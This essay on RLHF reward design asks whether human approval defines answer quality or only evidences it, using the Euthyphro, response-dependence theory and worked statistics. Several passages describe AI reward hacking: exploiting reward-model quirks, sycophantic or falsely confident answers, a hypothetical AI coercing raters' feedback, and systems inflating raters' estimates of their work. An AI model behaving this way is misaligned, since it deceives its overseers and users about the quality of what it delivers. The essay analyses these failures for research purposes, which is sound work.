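# Whether approval defines quality or is evidence of it in reward design

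## The question, and how approval becomes a reward

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (10a), Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A question of the same form arises for AI systems trained on human ratings. A rater (anyone whose judgments of a system's outputs are used to train it) reads two answers and prefers one. Does the rater approve of that answer because it is good, or is it good because the rater approves of it?

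Approval means a rater's favourable response to an output, given as a score, a choice between two outputs or a thumbs-up. Quality means whatever a task's outputs should have more of, which is open to dispute. Developers can build a working chatbot without settling whether approval defines quality or is evidence of it. But the answer determines whether a rater can be mistaken and what it would mean for a system to exploit its ratings instead of doing its job.

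### The argument in the *Euthyphro*

Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father for murder and says that doing so is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro eventually answers that the pious is what all the gods love. Cohen, in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, reads "love" as approval, which makes the ancient question very close to the modern one about reward design.

Socrates attacks the definition by substitution, in an argument that a philosophy course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Euthyphro* (2019), sets out in seven steps. Suppose "good" simply means "loved by the gods", and the gods love good things because they are good, as Euthyphro readily agrees. If we replace the word with its definition, the gods love good things because they love them, which is no reason. In Cohen's illustration, someone asked why he loves a woman who mistreats him replies "Just because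 I do", and so rejects the question.

Cohen's argument shows only that if the gods love pious things because they are pious, piety can't be defined as what the gods love. If the gods have other reasons, the definition should come from the features they respond to. If they love things for no reason, the argument doesn't apply.

The condition also matters for raters. Many of them have reasons for their choices because developers supply some. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 8* that OpenAI gave the raters of its InstructGPT model pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. A rater who picks an answer because it is true is responding to a quality the answer already had. A rater who likes one poem more than another and cannot say why is much closer to the man who likes something for no reason.

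Both options have a problem, which the MIT handout describes in the case of the gods. If the gods love the good because it is good, their love does not explain what goodness is. If their love makes things good, it is hard to see why anyone should care about goodness, or how calling the gods good praises them. The same problems apply to ratings. A developer who thinks raters detect quality still has to explain what quality is. If a developer thinks raters create quality, the claim that a new model gives better answers means only that raters prefer them.

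It is tempting to think that data could decide the matter, but a perfect match between approval and quality would not. Socrates himself grants, at 11b, that the gods love whatever is pious. As Cohen notes, "pious" and "god-loved" can apply to exactly the same things and the question of what piety is still stands. Imagine an audit of ten thousand answers in which raters approved of every good one and no bad one. Anyone who thinks that approval makes an answer good expected this, since on that view nothing else could have happened. Anyone who thinks that approval is a sign of goodness will conclude that the raters are superb. (The audit also needs some way of finding the good answers without asking the raters, and only one side believes there is such a way.)

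The two views differ about hypothetical cases. Suppose the same raters had preferred longer answers. If approval defines quality, longer answers would have been better, but if approval is only evidence of quality, the raters could instead have been worse judges. Counting actual ratings can't settle which view is right.

### From ratings to a reward

The best-known method of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow users' questions. They collect human judgments of its outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a program that predicts approval. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

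A rater may score a single answer from 1 to 5, press a thumbs-up, or say which of two answers is better and by how much. Most developers train only on which of two answers the rater preferred. Anthropic's early work collected judgments on an eight-point scale but reduced each judgment to the direction of the preference. If several people judge the same outputs, someone also has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, which Coyne (2026) counts as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

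This kind of choice is relative. The chosen answer is better than the alternative on the screen, but Lambert stresses that it is often not correct.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each output a score R. The probability that a rater prefers output y to output z, for the same prompt, is then

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{R(y)} + e^{R(z)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y) - R(z))}}$$

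The chance that y wins is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of y's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the two scores. The right-hand form shows that only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives y a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every output's score leaves these chances unchanged, so R has no natural zero. A high score can therefore show only that an answer would probably beat others, not that it is good.

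Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scored the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the fitting procedure makes a larger correction. The finished reward model can score answers that no person has read, which makes the next step practical.

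In that step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is there because a language model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better.

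Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the choices directly. Coyne argues that almost every question about the raters' role applies to these methods too. RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. For tasks such as mathematics, developers reward answers that a program verifies as correct, and AI models now supply part of the feedback that people used to give. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how the feedback for the latest models is divided between people and AI.

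This procedure is compatible with either answer to Socrates' question, although descriptions of it often imply one. Liu and colleagues introduce the score as an "unobserved reward measuring the quality" of a response. This implies that the quality exists before anyone chooses, and that each choice is noisy evidence of it. But the mathematics works equally well if the score is only a summary of how often an output would win, much as a chess rating summarises a player's results.

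### Quality, approval and score

Q stands for the quality of an output, A for the rater's approval of it, and R for the reward model's score.

Both sides agree that a reward model's score (R) can diverge from human approval (A), but they dispute whether approval can diverge from quality (Q). A reward model learns from a limited number of noisy choices, so it will sometimes mispredict approval. Lambert describes a test from Anthropic's early work in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and tracked its scores on both. The two scores rose together for roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second, though both reward models were predicting the same kind of approval.

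Gaming the reward, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without raising what it was meant to measure. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes it as exploiting errors and edge cases in the reward function. What counts as an error depends on what the developers meant the reward to measure. If they meant R to measure A, a system games the reward when R goes up and A does not. Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores; no rater would approve of the result.

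Suppose instead that they meant R to measure Q. Then a system can also game the reward while keeping the raters happy, for example by giving long, confident answers that people like but that help them no more than before. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes an extreme hypothetical case, an AI that forces people to give positive feedback by kidnapping their families. Nobody would think that the answers had improved, so someone who equates quality with approval has to explain why this feedback does not count. Researchers have also defined reward hacking formally, but their definitions assume a true reward to compare with the one in use and leave open what that true reward is.

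### Hard to check, or nothing to check

Developers turn to raters when they have no other way to score an output. "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer", as Lambert's lecture puts it. That conflates two situations. A long proof or a piece of security software may be very hard to check, but it either has a flaw or doesn't, and a rater who misses the flaw has made a mistake. With other tasks there may be nothing to check beyond somebody's judgment. In both cases developers have no answer key, and the rating form looks the same.

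Three examples show the range.

The simplest example is a short poem. In February 2025 Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, asked two chatbots for a poem about an optimistic goldfish. One replied in regular rhyme, the other in looser lines about a fish with a three-second memory. He contrasts asking which poem is better with asking who is president of the United States, which has a clear right answer. Some requirements for a poem can still be checked. If a user asks for every sentence to begin with the letter g, a few lines of code can verify that, though not whether the poem is good.

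In the next example, a user asks for advice on whether to leave a secure job that has become dull. The answer depends partly on facts about savings and how the next few years would go, but the user gives a thumbs-up within a minute, years before the consequences are clear. Even then, the user will see only how the option they chose turned out. The answer also depends on how much security is worth to the user, which may not be something an adviser can look up.

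The last is a rule for allocating scarce hospital beds, which could go to the patients most likely to survive with treatment or to those who will die soonest without it. Doctors can estimate how many people each rule would save, but that doesn't settle whether saving more people outweighs giving the sickest a chance. Most of the people whose lives depend on the answer are not among the raters.

Developers now often break a request down into a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies one by one, but this does not remove the difficulty. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It labels as a "Hard Rule" both that the answer must contain exactly five artifacts and that it must convey a sense of intrigue and mystery. The AI can check the first requirement by counting, but the second still depends on whether it judges the answer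 intriguing.

### What researchers say they are measuring

Much depends on what Q is, but most of the research literature does not define it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe what values are, yet 90% treat values as measurable and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them.

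The sample consists of papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works. Three of those works have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sample was likely to lean towards preferences from the start. The annotators also found it hard to say whether a paper defines values. They agreed about 75% of the time, but scored only 0.22 on a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 79% figure is therefore imprecise. Agreement was better for the preferences figure, at about 85%.

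*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, also reports a lack of definitions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that the preference-based approach dominates both theory and practice. Similarly, Coyne argues that developers rarely state what role raters' judgments are supposed to play.

There are four main candidates for that role. On the *defining view*, an output is good because raters approve of it. This makes quality response-dependent, like being funny, because it consists in how certain people would respond under certain conditions. On the *evidence view*, approval indicates a quality that the output has whether or not anyone approves. On the *merit view*, a good output is one that deserves approval, even if it never gets any. On the *authority view*, which Coyne develops for RLHF, raters have the right to settle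 what the system does whether or not their verdict is correct, so asking them which output they prefer need not be a request for evidence.

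## The view that approval defines quality

The weakest version of the view that approval defines quality says an answer is good simply because a rater pressed thumbs-up. If so, no rater can ever be wrong, and an AI can make its answers good by threatening raters until they approve. A stronger version compares quality to properties such as being red or being funny, which seem to depend on how people respond, though people can still be wrong about them.

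It is plausible that being red amounts to looking red to people with ordinary eyesight in decent light. A ripe tomato can therefore be red even if it looks grey in a dark room or a colour-blind shopper misjudges it. Humour is a more convincing case. It is hard to see what could make a joke funny if nobody would ever find it amusing, however well somebody told it. But a very funny joke may not amuse a listener who missed the pun or has just had bad news. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) give "humorous", "fashionable" and "nauseating" as plain examples of response-dependent concepts.

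Philosophers put the idea as a schema with blanks to fill in:

> x is good if and only if subjects S would have response R to x in conditions C.

In reward design, x is an output, S are the raters, R is approval and C are the favourable conditions. The schema defines quality by what raters would approve of under those conditions, so a joke can be funny before anyone tells it and an answer can be good before anyone reads it. This is useful when a reward model scores answers that no person will ever see. The schema also excludes the ratings in the kidnapper example, because the people who gave them were terrified, and terror is not a favourable condition.

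The view is attractive because it explains a lot. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, makes this case for moral values. Anyone who believes in values has to say what they are and how people find out about them. If a value is a disposition to produce a certain response in us, we find out about it by responding. Yates also treats the disposition as real, comparing it to the disposition of like charges to repel. If the response includes desire, the view also explains why people who judge something good tend to want it.

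Much of this also applies to ratings. A developer who thinks that a poem's quality exists independently of readers has to explain how an annotator can detect it in two minutes. If approval defines quality, the annotator needs no special faculty to detect it, because quality consists in how people like her react in the right circumstances.

### Why favourable conditions can't be "whatever it takes"

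Defining quality as what raters would approve of in favourable conditions is uninformative if favourable conditions are whatever conditions lead raters to the right verdict. The definition would never give a wrong result, but only because it would be trivially true. Yates gives the example of a square tile. A tile is square if and only if it would look square to people who can accurately identify shapes by sight, in conditions suited to judging shapes correctly. Yet nobody thinks that looking square is what makes a tile square. A similar statement can be made about any property. For example, a proof is valid if and only if a rater who never misses an error would pass it, but this is no reason to think that raters make proofs valid.

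The description of the conditions must not mention getting the answer right. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, requires this of every account of the kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that the philosopher Crispin Wright meets the requirement for colour by listing ordinary circumstances. An attentive observer with normal eyesight looks at a surface that is in full view and not too far away, in the light of a cloudy summer's day at noon. Wright prefers statistically normal conditions to ideal ones because he thinks "ideal" ends up meaning whatever helps people judge colour reliably.

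A developer would need to specify equally concrete conditions. For example, the rater might read the whole answer, have twenty minutes and a search engine, and earn the same whatever she chooses. If she still approves of clever nonsense, a defender of the view can't simply add the condition that nothing has fooled her, because being fooled here means approving of an answer that isn't good. The defender can require more time or information, but needs a reason for that too, a point the philosopher David Enoch has pressed against theories that idealise people's responses.

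### The accounts of 1989, and whether approval is arbitrary

The term "response-dependent" comes from Mark Johnston's contribution to a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Michael Smith reports that the three had discussed the subject extensively, but they still did not fully agree. Smith wanted an account of right action, while David Lewis wanted one of value in general.

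Johnston applied his term "response-dependent" to concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, "concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions". By 1998 he was applying it to properties. On this later definition, a property is response-dependent if a thing has it exactly when the thing is disposed to produce response R in all actual and possible subjects S under conditions C. This equivalence must hold necessarily and be knowable a priori, that is, by reflection alone.

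Lewis's definition is closer to everyday talk of value. Lewis later summarised it in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) as the claim that something of an appropriate kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He lists the questions this raises: what attitude valuing is, which category of things is appropriate, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is a necessary truth or merely happens to hold.

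A company that trains on ratings has settled most of these questions in practice, whether or not it meant to. The attitude is a click, the things judged are single responses to single prompts, the conditions are those of an annotator's shift or a user's lunch break, and "we" are whoever does the rating. Someone who thinks approval defines quality can reject all of these choices. Lewis, for instance, includes desire in the attitude, and a click need not express any desire.

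If value depends on our dispositions, it may look arbitrary, because different dispositions would seem to give different values. Lewis denies that his theory implies this but admits that "it comes too close for comfort". In a case Yates discusses, Simon Blackburn imagines that everyone comes to think it permissible to maltreat animals. Blackburn concludes that this would not make it permissible and would only show that "everyone has deteriorated".

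The standard reply, which philosophers call rigidifying, is to tie the definition to actual people and actual normal conditions. If surgeons swapped everyone's experiences of red and green overnight, the simple definition would make grass red tomorrow. Under the rigidified definition, grass would still be green but look red, because people's new reactions don't count. A developer could similarly define quality by how this year's raters would respond. Flattering answers would then be no better than before, even if next year's raters developed a weakness for flattery.

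Fixing the standard to this year's raters keeps quality from changing with the raters, but it doesn't explain why they should set it. If raters who love flattery had come first, they could have fixed the standard to themselves. Yates reports a further difficulty, raised by Sean Holland. In his example, people on one planet call actions good only if they are done out of duty, and people on another only if the consequences are good. If each planet ties "good" to its own inhabitants, the two populations mean different things by the word and so aren't disagreeing, though they seem to be having one of the oldest disputes in ethics. Mark Lebar replies that if the difference in temperament between the planets doesn't justify the difference in judgement, we needn't worry about their verdicts, but if it does, insisting on our own standard is chauvinism.

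Peter Railton would rather give up the fixed standard. He thinks "good" works more like "bitter" than like "red", since people readily accept that what is bitter to one person may be sweet to another. On this view, something is good for a population if that population's normal members would approve of it. The drawback is that cruelty would be good for any population that approves of it.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on the subject. If human beings had been different, different jokes would have been funny, and few people find this disturbing. Yates accepts that colours would change with our eyesight but is less sure about moral values. That seems right, so approval could define quality for goldfish poems but not for rules for allocating hospital beds. Even if a poem's quality depends on readers' responses, approval isn't arbitrary, because readers react to rhythm and surprise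 in fairly stable ways that a poet can learn.

### Wright's test

Johnston and Lewis explain what it would be for a quality to depend on responses. Wright offers a way to find out whether a particular quality does. He begins with what he calls the basic equation:

$$x \text{ is } F \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F, \text{ under conditions } C$$

The double arrow means "if and only if". Socrates and Euthyphro both accept such an equation for piety and the gods' love, and disagree about which side explains the other. Wright uses judgements as the response because he thinks reactions such as nausea and amusement are too crude for subjects like morality and meaning. He also moves the conditions to the front, because bringing them about can alter the thing judged, as when a chameleon changes colour once somebody turns on the light:

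$$C \text{ obtains} \;\rightarrow\; (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F)$$

Two examples show how the test works. If attentive listeners know the language and the references and have not heard a joke before, then the joke is funny if and only if they judge it funny. If attentive observers with normal eyesight see a tile in good light from enough angles, then the tile is square if and only if they judge it square. Both equations may well be true, but Wright sets four conditions that an equation must meet before we may conclude that the judgements settle the facts.

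One of Wright's tests is whether the equation is a priori, meaning that anyone who has the concept can know it by reflection, without doing research. The joke does well on this test, because someone who said that a joke amuses no suitable listener but is still hilarious would seem not to understand the word. The tile does badly, because a square has four equal sides and four right angles, and measurements with a ruler and a set square can show that any number of observers are wrong. We had to discover that people's eyes generally agree with the instruments, which Wright calls a "deep fact of experience".

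Substantiality rules out conditions of the form "whatever it takes". Both equations pass as they stand, but the one for jokes could easily become trivial again. This would happen if it required listeners to have a good sense of humour and that meant laughing at funny jokes. Developers who hire expert judges of poetry have the same problem, because on the defining view they need some mark of expertise other than picking the good poems.

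Independence requires that the conditions for judging a quality assume no facts about that quality. A square tile can look like a rhombus from the side, so an observer needs several looks, and combining them helps only if the tile kept its shape in the meantime. But making that a condition assumes that the tile had a shape before anybody judged it. Wright considers placing several observers around the object at once and taking the majority view. This might preserve independence, but a measurement with the ruler would still override the majority view. A joke needs only one hearing, but its conditions must still be worded carefully. They can exclude listeners who have just heard ten jokes, but excluding those who have just heard a funnier joke would assume that some jokes are funnier than others.

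The extremal condition rules out other explanations of why an equation passes. In Wright's example, someone who judges that she is in pain is in pain, and anyone with the concept of pain knows this. But her judgement is right because she feels the pain and can't miss it, not because judging creates it.

The joke is a weaker example than it seems, because amusement may be what makes a joke funny, and listeners may judge it funny because they notice that they are amused. Their judgement would then track their amusement, much as judgements about pain track pain, though amusement is still a human response. A defender of the defining view can accept this but has to decide which response defines quality. A rater may laugh at a pun and then mark it down because the guidelines discourage puns, and the reward model learns only from the mark.

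Wright concludes that colour passes all four tests and shape does not, and he puts moral values in neither class. The tile is the more useful example for AI outputs. If another procedure can show that the raters are wrong, as running a program can reveal a bug in code that looked fine, then their approval doesn't define that aspect of quality, however reliable they are.

### What the word "good" refers to

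Johnston and Philip Pettit both connect colour with human responses, but only Johnston's account makes colour itself depend on them. On his dispositional account, being red is having some feature or other that makes a thing look red. Pettit allows that "red" refers to an ordinary physical property, such as the proportions in which a surface reflects different wavelengths of light, and uses people's responses only to explain how the word came to refer to that property. Children learn the word from things that look red to them. When speakers disagree, they discount some appearances, such as those in dim light, so that they can all keep talking about the same thing. This practice determines which conditions count as favourable, so nobody has to list them in advance.

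Johnston's and Pettit's accounts differ greatly when applied to the word "good". For ratings, Johnston's account makes a good answer one that is disposed to win approval. On Pettit's, "good answer" would name whatever features cause approval in favourable conditions, perhaps accuracy together with clarity. An answer could have those features in a world without raters. Approval would fix what "good answer" refers to, and would from then on be evidence that an answer has those features. Yates doesn't count Pettit's theory as response-dependence in the traditional sense, and the theory gives little support to the view that approval defines quality.

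Pettit's account also depends on observers converging on one property. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Frank Jackson concede that this might not happen even in favourable conditions. Raters could easily fail to converge. If they like one answer for its brevity and another for its detail, "good answer" may not refer to any single feature. Johnston's account avoids this problem because both answers are still disposed to win approval. A defender of the defining view needs Johnston's account, but Johnston himself devised an objection to it.

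### "They approved because it was good"

People often explain a rater's choice by the quality of the answer. Johnston's *missing explanation argument* is meant to show that a dispositional account makes such explanations empty. He aimed it at colours, but it is easy to restate for ratings:

1. As a matter of definition, an answer is good if and only if it is disposed to win raters' approval in favourable conditions.
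2. Good answers are disposed to win approval because they are good.
3. Substituting the definition, good answers are disposed to win approval because they are disposed to win approval.

The third line explains nothing, so one of the first two must be rejected. Socrates used much the same substitution against Euthyphro, and Miller's *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how Johnston's argument applies to Euthyphro's view of piety. Johnston himself had defended a dispositional theory of colour and later gave it up, partly because of this argument.

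Peter Menzies and Pettit replied in 1993 that the question "why is it disposed to look red?" is ambiguous. It can be about what in the object gives it the disposition, or about what triggers the disposition on a particular occasion. The substitution yields an empty explanation only on the first reading. On the second, the thing looks red on this occasion because it is disposed to look red in such conditions, which explains a little.

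Someone who says that an audience laughed because a joke was funny rules out other causes, such as the comedian's clothes or a sign telling people to laugh. Similarly, a developer who reports that raters chose an answer because it was good may be ruling out a bribe, a misread question or an accidental click. The view that approval defines quality allows explanations of this kind, but it does not allow an answer's goodness to explain why the answer has the power to win approval. To explain that, a defender of the view has to point to particular features, such as accuracy or wit.

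But if raters approve of responses because they are accurate and witty, we could define quality by accuracy and wit and leave the raters out. Cohen drew the same conclusion about the gods' approval. A defender can answer that the list of features has no natural end and differs between a poem and a letter of condolence. Perhaps the features have nothing in common except that people approve of them. This answer is reasonable for poems but much weaker for factual questions, where it is obvious what the good responses have in common.

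The dispute about colour continued in 1998, when Johnston answered Menzies and Pettit at length, arguing that our idea of colour requires the reading on which the explanation is empty. Yates doubts that dispositions cause their manifestations at all. If they don't, even the thin explanation fails as a causal one. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that the argument defeats the usual formulation and proposes another. He compares the change to the move in the philosophy of mind from behaviourism, which treats mental states as dispositions to behave, to functionalism, which defines them by their causal roles.

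The argument does not apply to some concepts. As *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* points out, "it nauseated him because it was nauseating" was plausibly never a causal explanation, so a dispositional account of the nauseating gives up no such explanation. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where "because it was good" is a substantial explanation of raters' choices.

### Approval as a target

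One proposal in AI safety resembles the defining view so closely that it is easy to take for an application of it. In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano described an *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* restates the idea as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the degree to which the human operator would consider *a* good "upon reflection". This fits the schema exactly, with the operator as S, a favourable verdict as R and reflection as C.

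The proposal is an alternative to giving an AI a goal, such as a function that scores possible futures, and letting the AI pursue it. Christiano argues that judging actions is far easier than judging futures. People might have to learn more than humanity knows and settle every question about what they value before they could evaluate a whole future, which may span billions of years. An operator needs to know only what the AI knows to evaluate its next action well enough to guide it.

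His other arguments also concern safety. If users tell an AI to switch off and would approve of its doing so, it shuts down even if it believes it could serve them better by carrying on. Developers can also leave hard questions about rational choice open, because if following the AI's current theory meant doing something repugnant, the operator would disapprove and the AI wouldn't do it.

Using approval as a training target does not imply that approval makes an action good. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To train it to choose well, the operator only needs to work out which box is the better bet on the AI's own information and within its limited thinking time. If the evidence points to the first box but the diamond is in the second, the operator approves of opening the first, and the AI is right to open it, even though it won't find the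 diamond there. Christiano noted a similar gap in 2014, when he wrote that an AI playing chess should make good moves rather than moves its overseer thinks are good. His approval-directed agent can fall short of that standard, but he accepted this shortcoming because he expected the design to be easier to specify and more forgiving of errors. Someone who sees approval as evidence of quality could choose approval as the target for the same reasons.

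The word "reflection" raises the problem of favourable conditions again, and Christiano calls defining it a tricky philosophical problem. He prefers to have a person actually do the reflecting, for instance by spending a week examining a decision with the help of existing AI systems, and to train on the verdicts. A week with AI assistance is the kind of concrete condition that Wright demands. Christiano leaves open whether such a limited process would inform the person well enough, and there is a separate risk that the AI's proposals would distort the person's judgement. Both concerns would matter much less if the week's verdict defined which decisions were good.

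MONA, a later training method, also rewards individual steps by approval. As David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025), the AI receives two rewards at each step. One is for how well it has done at the task, and is often zero until it achieves the outcome. The other is for how much sense humans think the step makes in the long run. Lindner describes the approval part as mostly "evaluating the long-term impact of an intermediate action". A step has that impact whether or not anyone approves of it, so approval here is a forecast of the impact.

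## The view that approval is evidence of quality

On the evidence view, every rating can be wrong, just as a forecast in MONA can. It is a more or less reliable report of an output's quality:

$$A = Q + \varepsilon$$

The rating A combines the quality Q with the rater's error ε (epsilon), and developers see only A. Similarly, a thermometer reading combines the room's temperature with the thermometer's error, but it does not change the temperature.

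On this view, quality does not depend on approval, though it may still depend on facts about people. The best holiday plan for a traveller, for example, depends on what she enjoys. But if she gives a thumbs-up to a plan that schedules a museum visit for a day when the museum is closed, the plan is still flawed because she won't be able to get in.

How well a rating indicates an answer's quality depends on the kind of errors raters make. Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, mostly cancel out if ten people rate the same answer. But if the error is systematic, such as a common tendency to overrate confident answers, most of the ten will probably overrate a confident answer, and their agreement will look like a sign of reliability.

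### Reward as a target and as a clue

In an online discussion of reward functions, one participant called a reward "constitutive" if it is what a system is supposed to maximise, and "evidential" if it only provides information about some further value. A system that treated its reward as evidence would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later learn that what looked valuable was not. Another participant objected that a reward function is whatever function a learning algorithm uses as its reward, and that how we interpret it doesn't change what the code does. He asked for an example of each kind of algorithm.

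The first participant answered that ordinary reinforcement learning is the constitutive kind, because the system learns to predict and maximise the number it receives. But a programmer could also write an algorithm that maximises its estimate of a hidden quantity and treats each reward as a noisy measurement of it.

The objection that this distinction makes no difference is correct for RLHF as developers usually practise it. Training uses the reward model's score as the reward and increases it, whatever anybody believes about approval. The distinction still matters in algorithms that keep a separate estimate of the unobserved quality. It also affects what developers do, because those who regard ratings as evidence of quality have a reason to check them against other evidence.

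*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a quantity, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and uses the human's actions as evidence to narrow the range.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot considers all values of θ equally likely and knows that the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3 and uses the average, 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for a mixed batch.

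The human sometimes does best by making something other than what she likes most. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her, compared with 1 for one of each. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make a mixed batch worth 50, so she should make one of each. She chooses this to inform the robot about her values, and reading it as her favourite outcome would be a mistake.

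The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related method, inverse reward design, in which the system treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of the one they meant.

Both methods need an assumption about how people's actions relate to their aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behaviour to be. The robot learned nothing from the behaviour when it expected it to be random, and could not tell many values of θ apart when it expected it to be perfect. An intermediate expectation worked best. Their game also assumes that the human knows θ, which is plausible for her taste in stationery but not for whether a long proof is valid.

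### Choosing the best-rated of 1,000 outputs

Even random errors matter once developers select outputs by their ratings. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, a rater scores them all and the developer keeps the top-rated one. Each rating is the answer's quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves (normal distributions) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ratings then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

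The expected quality of an output with rating *a* is

$$E[Q \mid A = a] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, a = \frac{a}{2}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of quality and error. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 2.3, half its rating. It won partly because it was good and partly because the rater happened to overrate it. It is still far better than an answer picked at random, which has an expected quality of 0.

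Now suppose 1 answer in 100 has a trait, such as an authoritative tone, that adds 4 to its rating and nothing to its quality. About ten of the 1,000 answers have the trait, and one of them gets the highest rating about 94% of the time. The top answer's rating rises to about 6.2, while its expected quality falls to about 1.2. The developer could have gotten about the same expected quality by choosing from only 14 answers if none had the trait.

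Averaging over more raters reduces random error much more than it reduces error caused by the trait. The table compares one rater with the average of ten. The ten raters' random errors are independent, but they all add 4 for the trait.

| Raters | Trait present? | Winner's rating | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| One | Yes | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Ten, averaged | No | 3.4 | 3.1 |
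| Ten, averaged | Yes | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result of this kind. Let g be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of outputs that score no higher than it does. Choosing the best of N outputs changes the trait's frequency by

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

The last term, U to the power N − 1, is the chance that none of the other N − 1 outputs scores higher. If outputs with the trait are more likely to win than the rest, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common. In the example above, it goes from 1% of the answers to about 94% of the winners. The paper proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any trait that the starting model sometimes produces.

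Some errors are harmless. In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward should be dangerous, and the other replies that an approximation is fine if it is accurate everywhere. If ratings never differ from quality by more than *c*, the top-rated output is at most 2*c* worse than the best one, because the rater can have overrated the top-rated output by at most *c* and underrated the best one by at most *c*. The damage in the example came from a large error on 1% of the answers. A developer who carefully audited 50 answers at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the misrated ones.

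### Errors that raters share

The same dialogue starts from a claim by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If he is right, a system that learns to predict ratings perfectly will learn the errors too. In the dialogue's example, someone spends 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line, but the lines may make up only about 30% of their memory of the day. A rating given that evening will predictably overstate how enjoyable the day was while it lasted.

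Raters can also underrate things, which can cause problems too. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who studies the problem mathematically, gave Filan an example from his childhood. A boy who has to clean the house can sweep dirt under the sofa so that his parents think the house is cleaner than it is. He can also keep carrying his broom through the living room so that they notice how hard he is working. The second trick corrects an underestimate, but it slows the cleaning and interrupts their television. Emmons and his co-authors proved that a system which maximises its raters' estimates, but falls short of what they really want, must either inflate those estimates, sacrifice something the raters want in order to correct underestimates, or do both.

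Some ratings consist entirely of the error term, ε, and carry no information about quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite survey research from the 1960s in which people answered the same political question months apart, often almost at random. Many had no opinion and answered anyway. Similarly, a rater with no view about two chatbot replies still has to click on one of them.

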